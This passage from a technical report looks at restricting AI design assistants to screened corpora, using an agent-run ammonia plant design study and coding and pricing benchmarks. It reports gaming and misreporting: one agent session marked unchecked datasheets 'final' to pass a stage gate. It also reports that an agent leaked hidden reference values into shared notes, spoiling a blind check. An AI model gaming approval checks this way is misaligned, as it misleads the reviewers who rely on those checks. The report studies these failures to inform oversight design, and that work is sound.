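The benchmark can show which model or search method works best on a given collection, and other people can repeat the test because the collection never changes. It doesn't measure what users lose when a builder closes off the web, because it had no live-web condition and its questions are general rather than scientific. Chen and colleagues also dropped 436 of their original 1,266 questions, mostly because they couldn't collect or confirm the evidence. A person could answer some of those questions with a browser but not from a fixed corpus.

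### The missing test of a screened corpus

None of these collections had been screened as a restricted assistant requires. The EMBL service comes closest. It leaves out sections such as funding and ethics approval, and a model using it could still answer most LitQA2 questions (78.9%), but it keeps the methods sections, which include supplier names. The other tests used papers, abstracts or web pages without removing prices, vendors or procedures.

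The formula can roughly estimate how much screening might reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, the filter removed 103,600 of a million passages, or 10.4%. Suppose the corpus originally contained the answers to 80% of users' questions, each in a single passage, and the removals were spread evenly. Coverage would fall to about 72%. With the LitQA2 scores for $A_{in}$ and $A_{out}$, accuracy would fall from 66.6% to 61.5%.

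The loss would be much smaller if each answer appeared in two places. The filter would remove both copies only about 1% of the time, and accuracy would fall by half a point. Cutting out only the restricted words would also preserve most answers. But accuracy would fall more on questions about particular components than on questions about theory, because answers about components are often in the same passage as a price or an order code. These losses may matter most in design work.

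A builder can measure the loss in accuracy directly by having the same model answer the same questions using the corpus before and after screening. The questions should come from users rather than the documents. If the model gets 14 of 200 questions right only before screening and four right only afterwards, the estimated loss is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. That is enough to show that screening reduced accuracy, but the builder would need several hundred more questions to tell a small loss from a serious one.

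## Usefulness lost in engineering design and laboratory work

Design work is harder to score than question answering because a design has hundreds of parts and no answer key. Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same design system with and without institutional facts. The closest substitute is a full record of an unrestricted system at work, since a reader can check which outputs needed such facts. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) contains such a record for an ammonia plant that AI agents designed in October 2026.

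### The ammonia study

The brief was for a plant near Rotterdam that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. Every agent session used Claude Opus 5.5. The agents edited a shared set of text files describing the plant, and ordinary programs, including some scripts the agents wrote, did the calculations. DWSIM, an open-source process simulator, solved for the flows, temperatures and pressures. Other programs checked the files against 466 rules, for example that every instrument on a drawing must also be in the instrument list.

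A concept stage of three sessions took 40 minutes. Schweidtmann then wrote a longer brief, and another 60 sessions ran over about 27 hours. Typically one session did a piece of work and another reviewed it. API fees for the 56 design sessions across both stages were USD 224. Software fixes and the final comparison against published plants brought the recorded total to USD 255. Neither figure includes the session that coordinated the others, Schweidtmann's own time or an engineer's review.

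For that money the agents produced a process with 62 steps, a simulation that reached 1,499 tonnes a day, 14 sheets of piping and instrumentation diagrams, datasheets for 52 pieces of equipment, a 3D layout and a cost estimate. They also drafted a HAZOP study, a review of what would happen at each point of a plant if the flow, temperature or pressure went wrong.

No independent engineer has reviewed the design, and the sessions that reviewed it ran the same model as the sessions that produced it. Three of the eight relief valves still lack a required capacity, and the models of the furnace, steam and refrigeration systems are simplified. The study is good evidence that agents can work through the many documents needed to design a plant for a well-known process, but it provides none that the plant would work.

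The agents were not restricted to a closed corpus. They used the web in at least two sessions, and the model's training data presumably included a great deal about ammonia plants.

### Outputs that needed institutional facts

The last column of this table is an analysis of the study's outputs. Schweidtmann did not test a version without institutional facts.

| Output | Institutional facts behind it | What a stripped system could still deliver |
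|---|---|---|
| Process and simulation | Almost none, though one gas-recovery unit needs a vendor's performance data | All of it, with the same gap |
| Piping diagrams, equipment lists, control loops | Few beyond technical standards | Nearly all |
| 3D layout | Few beyond rules on spacing and access | Nearly all, if the builder keeps those rules |
| HAZOP study | A risk matrix, which records how much risk a firm accepts | Scenarios and safeguards, but no ratings |
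| Relief study | Technical codes | The loads, if the builder keeps the codes |
| Emissions | None for the plant itself | The plant's own emissions |
| Cost estimate and economic assessment | Equipment costs, rates, energy prices, a CO₂ price, an import price | Equipment sizes, lengths of pipe, energy used per tonne |
| Plausibility check | Published ranges for existing plants | Nothing, unless a person runs the check |

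The simulation depended little on outside facts. Its main process file has 268 values that were calculated, 135 that the agents assumed and 20 that they took from a source. About 95% of the values were therefore calculated or assumed, and a closed-corpus assistant could have made the same assumptions. Nobody has checked whether those assumptions are good. For example, the agents assumed that the gas-recovery unit recovers 90% of the hydrogen, and noted that they needed vendor data.

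The economic assessment is the clearest loss. It puts the cost of the plant's ammonia at €688 a tonne over the plant's life, compared with €439 for imports, so the plant is not worth building under these assumptions. At 2025 Dutch industrial prices, each tonne of ammonia requires about €320 of gas (28.0 gigajoules at €11.40 each) and €60 of electricity (0.589 megawatt-hours at €101 each). The 1.56 tonnes of CO₂ emitted add about €115, at €74 a tonne. About 70% of the €688 therefore depends on three prices that someone had to look up, before any credit for the steam the plant exports.

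A stripped system could supply all the quantities in that calculation, and a person with a spreadsheet could add the prices in a few minutes. The same person could also work out how cheap gas would have to be for the plant to match imports:

$$11.4-\frac{688-439}{28.0}\approx 2.5$$

euros per gigajoule, with everything else unchanged. (The import price is for the US Gulf Coast and leaves out freight, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.) What the firm would lose is a system that notices by itself that the project is a bad idea. It could make up for this by doing the sum early. The concept stage, which cost USD 12, already produced a process whose flows balanced, and that is enough for a rough energy cost. Nobody needs 14 sheets of piping diagrams for a plant that loses to imports.

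Prices also affect choices within the design. The agents gave every compressor an electric motor, whereas many ammonia plants use steam turbines. Which drive is cheaper depends partly on the ratio of electricity to gas prices, which is about 2.5 per gigajoule at the Dutch prices. A person can give the assistant this ratio without either price, but someone has to realise that it matters, and an assistant that has picked electric motors by default may not request it.

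The plausibility check compared the design with the European Union's reference document on best available techniques for ammonia and with a roadmap from the International Energy Agency. The loop pressure of 154 bar and process CO₂ of 1.16 tonnes per tonne of ammonia were within the published ranges of 100–250 bar and 1.15–1.40 tonnes. Net energy use was 27.0 gigajoules per tonne, slightly below the published range of 27.6–31.8, but it rises to 30.1 if the electricity comes from a power station with 40% efficiency. The check could not cover nitrogen oxides in the flue gas because the agents never modelled them. A permit for a real plant would almost certainly limit these emissions, so this part of the design was incomplete even with full access to regulations.

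Restricting a design system therefore preserves most of its drawings and calculations, but not its answer to "should we build it?" Liang and colleagues' agent, which had no cost tool, is a small working example of what remains. Besides working on the methanol column described earlier, the agent built a new process either step by step with a user or from a single request. The researchers found the step-by-step mode reliable and the single-request mode useful for a quick first version. They still consider expert oversight necessary because the agent oversimplified and made calculation errors.

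### The reference values that one agent found

The plausibility check needed reference values that the designing agents hadn't seen, since an agent that knows the expected answer can steer towards it. The coordinating session wrote the values down before the engineering stage, stored them on a separate project branch that no design session opened, and left them out of every instruction.

One design session found them anyway. Its task included looking for data it could cite, so it searched the web and downloaded the EU reference document. There it saw the ranges for net energy, loop pressure and conversion, and figures for gas consumption. It then copied the gas figures into the project's decision log, where the session that later ran the plausibility check also saw them.

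This probably did little damage. Gas use was already about 27.8 gigajoules per tonne before the search, and it ended at 28.0 because of a gas composition that Schweidtmann had approved. Schweidtmann found no other value that moved towards the reference figures, but can't rule out some influence.

Builders of restricted assistants can learn from this small failure. The agent was not trying to get around any restriction. The people running the project had hidden their copy of the numbers, but the original was still on a public website the agent could reach. A closed corpus without the EU document, combined with a tool allowlist without web search, would have prevented the download. These restrictions would not have removed what Claude Opus 5.5 already knew about ammonia plants, and the reference values came from a session of that same model. Once one session had written the numbers into a shared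 file, they spread through ordinary teamwork, so builders have to screen an assistant's working notes as well as its sources.

### What the planted faults say about screening rules

Schweidtmann tested the 466 rules by planting faults in copies of the finished design. People or agents who knew the rules wrote 19 faults, such as a pipe enlarged in the line list but not on the drawing, and the checks caught all of them.

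A separate agent session then wrote 12 more faults, working from a copy of the design without the rules, the reviews or the agents' instructions. The checks identified four: a mistyped valve tag, a vessel placed on top of another, an altered risk rating, and an emergency trip that shared its sensor with the control system it was supposed to back up. They reported the last only as information, which would not have blocked the change. For five others, the checks reported only that a file had changed or was out of date. They reported nothing for the remaining three, one of which made a valve open instead of close when its control failed. The checks also missed four further values that were implausible but agreed with the rest of the files, including a pressure that was wrong by a factor of ten.

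A rule-based screening filter has the same weakness as the hospital software that missed internal telephone numbers. If the person who wrote a rule for currency signs also writes the test passages, most of the test prices will have currency signs, and the test will mainly confirm that the rule runs. A builder should have someone who has not seen the filter write the planted facts, and should trust only the score from that test.

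However, the figure of four in twelve can't be used to estimate filter recall. With only twelve faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The engineering rules compare files with one another, whereas a text filter judges one passage at a time, and a trained classifier can recognise wordings that nobody listed. The same model also produced both the design and the faults, and a human engineer might plant different faults.

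An experiment with a larger change also shows that a design can pass automated checks and still be faulty. In one session, an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20% in 49 minutes, for USD 8.55, and the checks then reported no errors. The agent had increased the flows but had not enlarged any pipes or vessels, and it calculated that gas in 36 lines would now move faster than the design allowed. The checks missed this because no rule compared a flow with the size of its pipe. The agent reported these problems and described its own new cost figures as untrustworthy, so a restricted assistant that gives no cost figures may lose less usefulness than it seems to.

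### Safety codes

Several of the faults the checks missed would violate engineering codes or ordinary safe practice. One was a relief valve set to open above the pressure its vessel can withstand. Another was plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where that steel can become brittle. A simulator will still solve the flows through either. An assistant that has the equations but not the codes can therefore produce a design that is consistent and well drawn but dangerous.

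The bracket from the start of this reference is a simple case. It is strong enough for the 200 N load, but its tip bends by

$$\delta=\frac{4FL^3}{Ebh^3}\approx 0.9\text{ mm}$$

where $E$ is the alloy's stiffness, about 69,000 megapascals at room temperature. Some structural codes limit a cantilever's deflection to 1/200 of its length, which would be 0.4 mm here. If that limit applied, the 6 mm plate would fail and an 8 mm plate would pass. Nothing in the physics supplies the figure of 1/200. People chose it because they had found that more bending causes trouble, and an assistant without it would call the bracket fine.

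The best evidence on how much design codes matter to AI design comes from building structures. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents design beams, trusses and frames to Chinese codes. A separate program calculated the stresses and deflections, and a checker compared them with the codes' limits. If a design failed, the model received a list of violations (for example, that the deflection was 21% over the limit, so the section should be deeper) and tried again, up to ten times. Across 44 cases, 56.8% of designs complied when the model had one try without this feedback, and 98.6% complied when it could use the feedback to revise them. Compliance didn't differ detectably between the two language models tested.

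The result suggests that part of the conflict can be avoided by putting the limits in the checker, so that the model can design to them without having the code in its corpus. Luo and colleagues' system also cites the clause behind each violation. A restricted assistant could show that citation to the engineer and give the model only the percentage. However, Luo and colleagues didn't test removing the codes. Their models had probably read about the codes in training, so a model that had never encountered them might do worse than 56.8% at first. A checker also enforces only the limits someone has programmed, and the planted faults in the ammonia plant show how much those limits can miss.

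The case for withholding parts of codes is strongest for the parts about approval, and the ammonia study gives a mild example. A project stage could pass only if every piece of equipment had a datasheet marked "final", but the agents' instructions said that a completed datasheet stays a draft until somebody checks it. One session marked its datasheets final so that they would count. A reviewing session caught this, and eight other jobs stopped and reported a problem rather than weaken a requirement. But the session that cheated could do so because it knew exactly what the stage required, and an agent that knew only to fill in the datasheet would not have had that shortcut.

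A builder can separate technical findings from approval status. The model needs findings such as a pipe crossing a walkway or a wall that is too thin. It doesn't need information about which labels a reviewer counts, how many warnings the reviewer will tolerate, or what happens after sign-off. The two can't always be separated. In the pressure-vessel formula, for example, the required wall thickness depends on the amount of inspection, so the engineer should choose the level of inspection and give the assistant the resulting factor.

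When separation fails and a mistake could hurt someone, the builder should keep the pressure-vessel code and accept the leakage, because the harm from an unsafe vessel is concrete and the benefit of hiding one inspection rule from an engineering assistant is speculative. If the safety argument for hiding the rule still seems strong enough to forbid the code, the assistant shouldn't do that kind of design. Letting it design vessels without the code is the worst option, because its drawings will look as finished as those made with the code.

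### When the supplier changes an experiment

In laboratory work, a supplier's name can stand in for a technical fact that nobody has measured. Leadbeater's group had reported that the Suzuki coupling, a standard way of joining two carbon-based molecules, could work without its usual palladium catalyst. Arvela, Leadbeater and colleagues (2005) corrected this in *A Reassessment of the Transition-Metal Free Suzuki-Type Coupling Methodology*. The commercial sodium carbonate they had used was contaminated with palladium, and as little as 50 parts per billion was enough to catalyze the reaction.

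Suppose a second laboratory buys purer sodium carbonate and the reaction fails. Its chemists ask a closed-corpus assistant why. If screening has reduced every sodium carbonate entry to the chemical name, the assistant can't tell that the successful runs all used sodium carbonate from the same source. It may suggest a higher temperature or a longer reaction time, and the chemists could spend weeks testing those changes.

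Replacing the supplier's name with a list of measured impurities would work only if somebody had measured the impurity that mattered. Before the correction, few people would have tested a common salt for palladium at that level. Consistent code names are a better substitute. If the builder replaces the original details with a label such as "supplier A, grade 2, lot 7" and uses the same label everywhere, the assistant can still detect that the reaction works only with supplier A. A person who holds the key can then look up the company. The model may sometimes infer a well-known supplier from a grade name, but for most laboratories keeping the clue is worth that risk.

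### Getting prices and legal limits from elsewhere

A firm that restricts its design assistant still needs prices, legal limits and approvals. It can have a person supply them, hand the work to a separate system, or make exceptions that let the assistant see particular facts.

The ammonia project already relied on a person for several of these facts. On the morning before the basic design sign-off, Schweidtmann answered questions that the agents had referred to him. He approved a typical gas composition, allowed them to assume a risk matrix, and let them look up rates and a cost index in published sources. In a real project, these would come from a supply contract, a company policy and a purchasing department. The whole engineering stage needed eight interventions, counting the brief. Apart from the equipment costs, the economic assessment depended on four prices, a discount rate and a lifetime,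 which a person could enter in a minute or two.

Typing in figures by hand takes less effort than finding the right ones, keeping them current and noticing when one is missing. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, describe copying data by hand as one of the largest wastes of time in current projects and a common source of inconsistency. They want engineers to define each value once and have every document refer to it. (The paper is an opinion piece, and Demeyer's company develops software for this kind of work.) A restricted project can follow the same rule by keeping the supplied numbers in one file, with units, source and date. The calculation tools can read the file, and the model can be given only the entries it needs.

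A missing limit is more dangerous than a wrong one, because nobody will check a limit they don't know about. The assistant can help by listing the kinds of limit its design is likely to face, such as noise at the site boundary or the highest permitted metal temperature, and leaving the values for an engineer to fill in. The engineer must then be able to recognise an incomplete list. Both papers raise the concern that junior engineers will lose the routine checking that teaches them this.

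This remedy restores little information, only the numbers and what the model can infer from them. A gas price would hardly help the model deceive a reviewer. But the numbers will spread through the project's files, as the reference figures did in the ammonia study, so the firm should treat any supplied value as available to every later session.

A separate system for purchasing and compliance saves people's time but is more expensive to build. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) suggests how well a language model would do the purchasing. Agents read a description of a chemical reaction and had to work out the cost of its ingredients from a frozen database of 230,775 supplier quotes. Across 1,427 reactions, the best agent came within 25% of the right answer 50.6% of the time and did worse than the human reference. The agents failed to identify chemicals, chose packs that didn't meet the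 requirements, and sometimes kept searching until they ran out of steps.

The right answers in that test came from ordinary software following a fixed rule of buying the smallest pack that is large enough. Pack sizes matter a lot at laboratory scale. If a reaction needs 0.15 g of a reagent and yields 0.16 g of product, and the smallest pack is 1 g for $20, the reagent used is worth only $3, but buying the pack adds $125 to the cost per gram of product. So if the design assistant produces a clean list of identified chemicals and masses, a plain program can calculate the purchase cost, and the second language model may be unnecessary.

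The list must also include the purity the experiment requires. The benchmark accepts any quote of at least 95% purity, but a bottle that just meets this standard could contain a million times as much of some impurity as the 50 parts per billion of palladium that drove the Suzuki reaction. Only the chemist or the design assistant has the information to judge whether this matters, so the purchasing program can't be left to choose the cheapest acceptable bottle. Design and purchasing could be divided in a similar way in electronics, although Su and colleagues build the search for in-stock parts into the design system.

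Compliance is harder to automate with a plain program because many requirements need judgement. In the ammonia run, reviewing and fixing accounted for about a quarter of the design cost, or nearly half if the sessions that closed out unfinished work are included. A compliance system that caused a similar amount of rework would add perhaps USD 60 to USD 100 in API charges. This is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but an engineer still has to check the result. Schweidtmann and Demeyer note that a reviewing agent built on the same model as the designer isn't truly independent, and they treat its output as evidence for a human reviewer. It is also unsettled who is liable for a design that one agent drafts and another accepts.

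The second system's replies can reveal facts that were withheld from the design assistant. For example, "the inspector will ask for a fatigue calculation, so add one" reveals how approval works. Replies from a fixed list, such as "wall too thin by 12%" or "refer to an engineer", reveal much less. But reviewers in the ammonia project sent work back 13 times, and an assistant that remembers that many rejections will start to learn what passes, even from fixed replies. The firm can limit this by starting each design session without the history of earlier verdicts, though the assistant will then repeat some mistakes.

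Together, the two systems also contain all the information the restriction was supposed to keep apart. Drexler's warning that safe components can form a risky whole applies here. If the second system can change the design or start the design assistant on new tasks, the firm has in effect rebuilt an unrestricted assistant.

Exceptions approved one at a time suit unforeseen needs, such as when an engineer wants the assistant to read one clause of a foreign standard. They are easy to set up but slow to obtain. Schweidtmann left the agents running overnight and did not answer their questions until 08:52 the next morning. A person who handles dozens of requests a week will also start approving them without much thought, as with the harmless scripts described earlier.

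An exception usually lets in more information than the request required, just as the ammonia agent's search for citable figures also turned up the ranges that the project was trying to hide. The approver should read the document and pass on only the number. If the assistant needs the surrounding text, the approver can release that passage for a single session and delete it from the assistant's notes afterwards. A fact requested every week should be listed in the specification as a tolerated fact, because the assistant effectively has it already.
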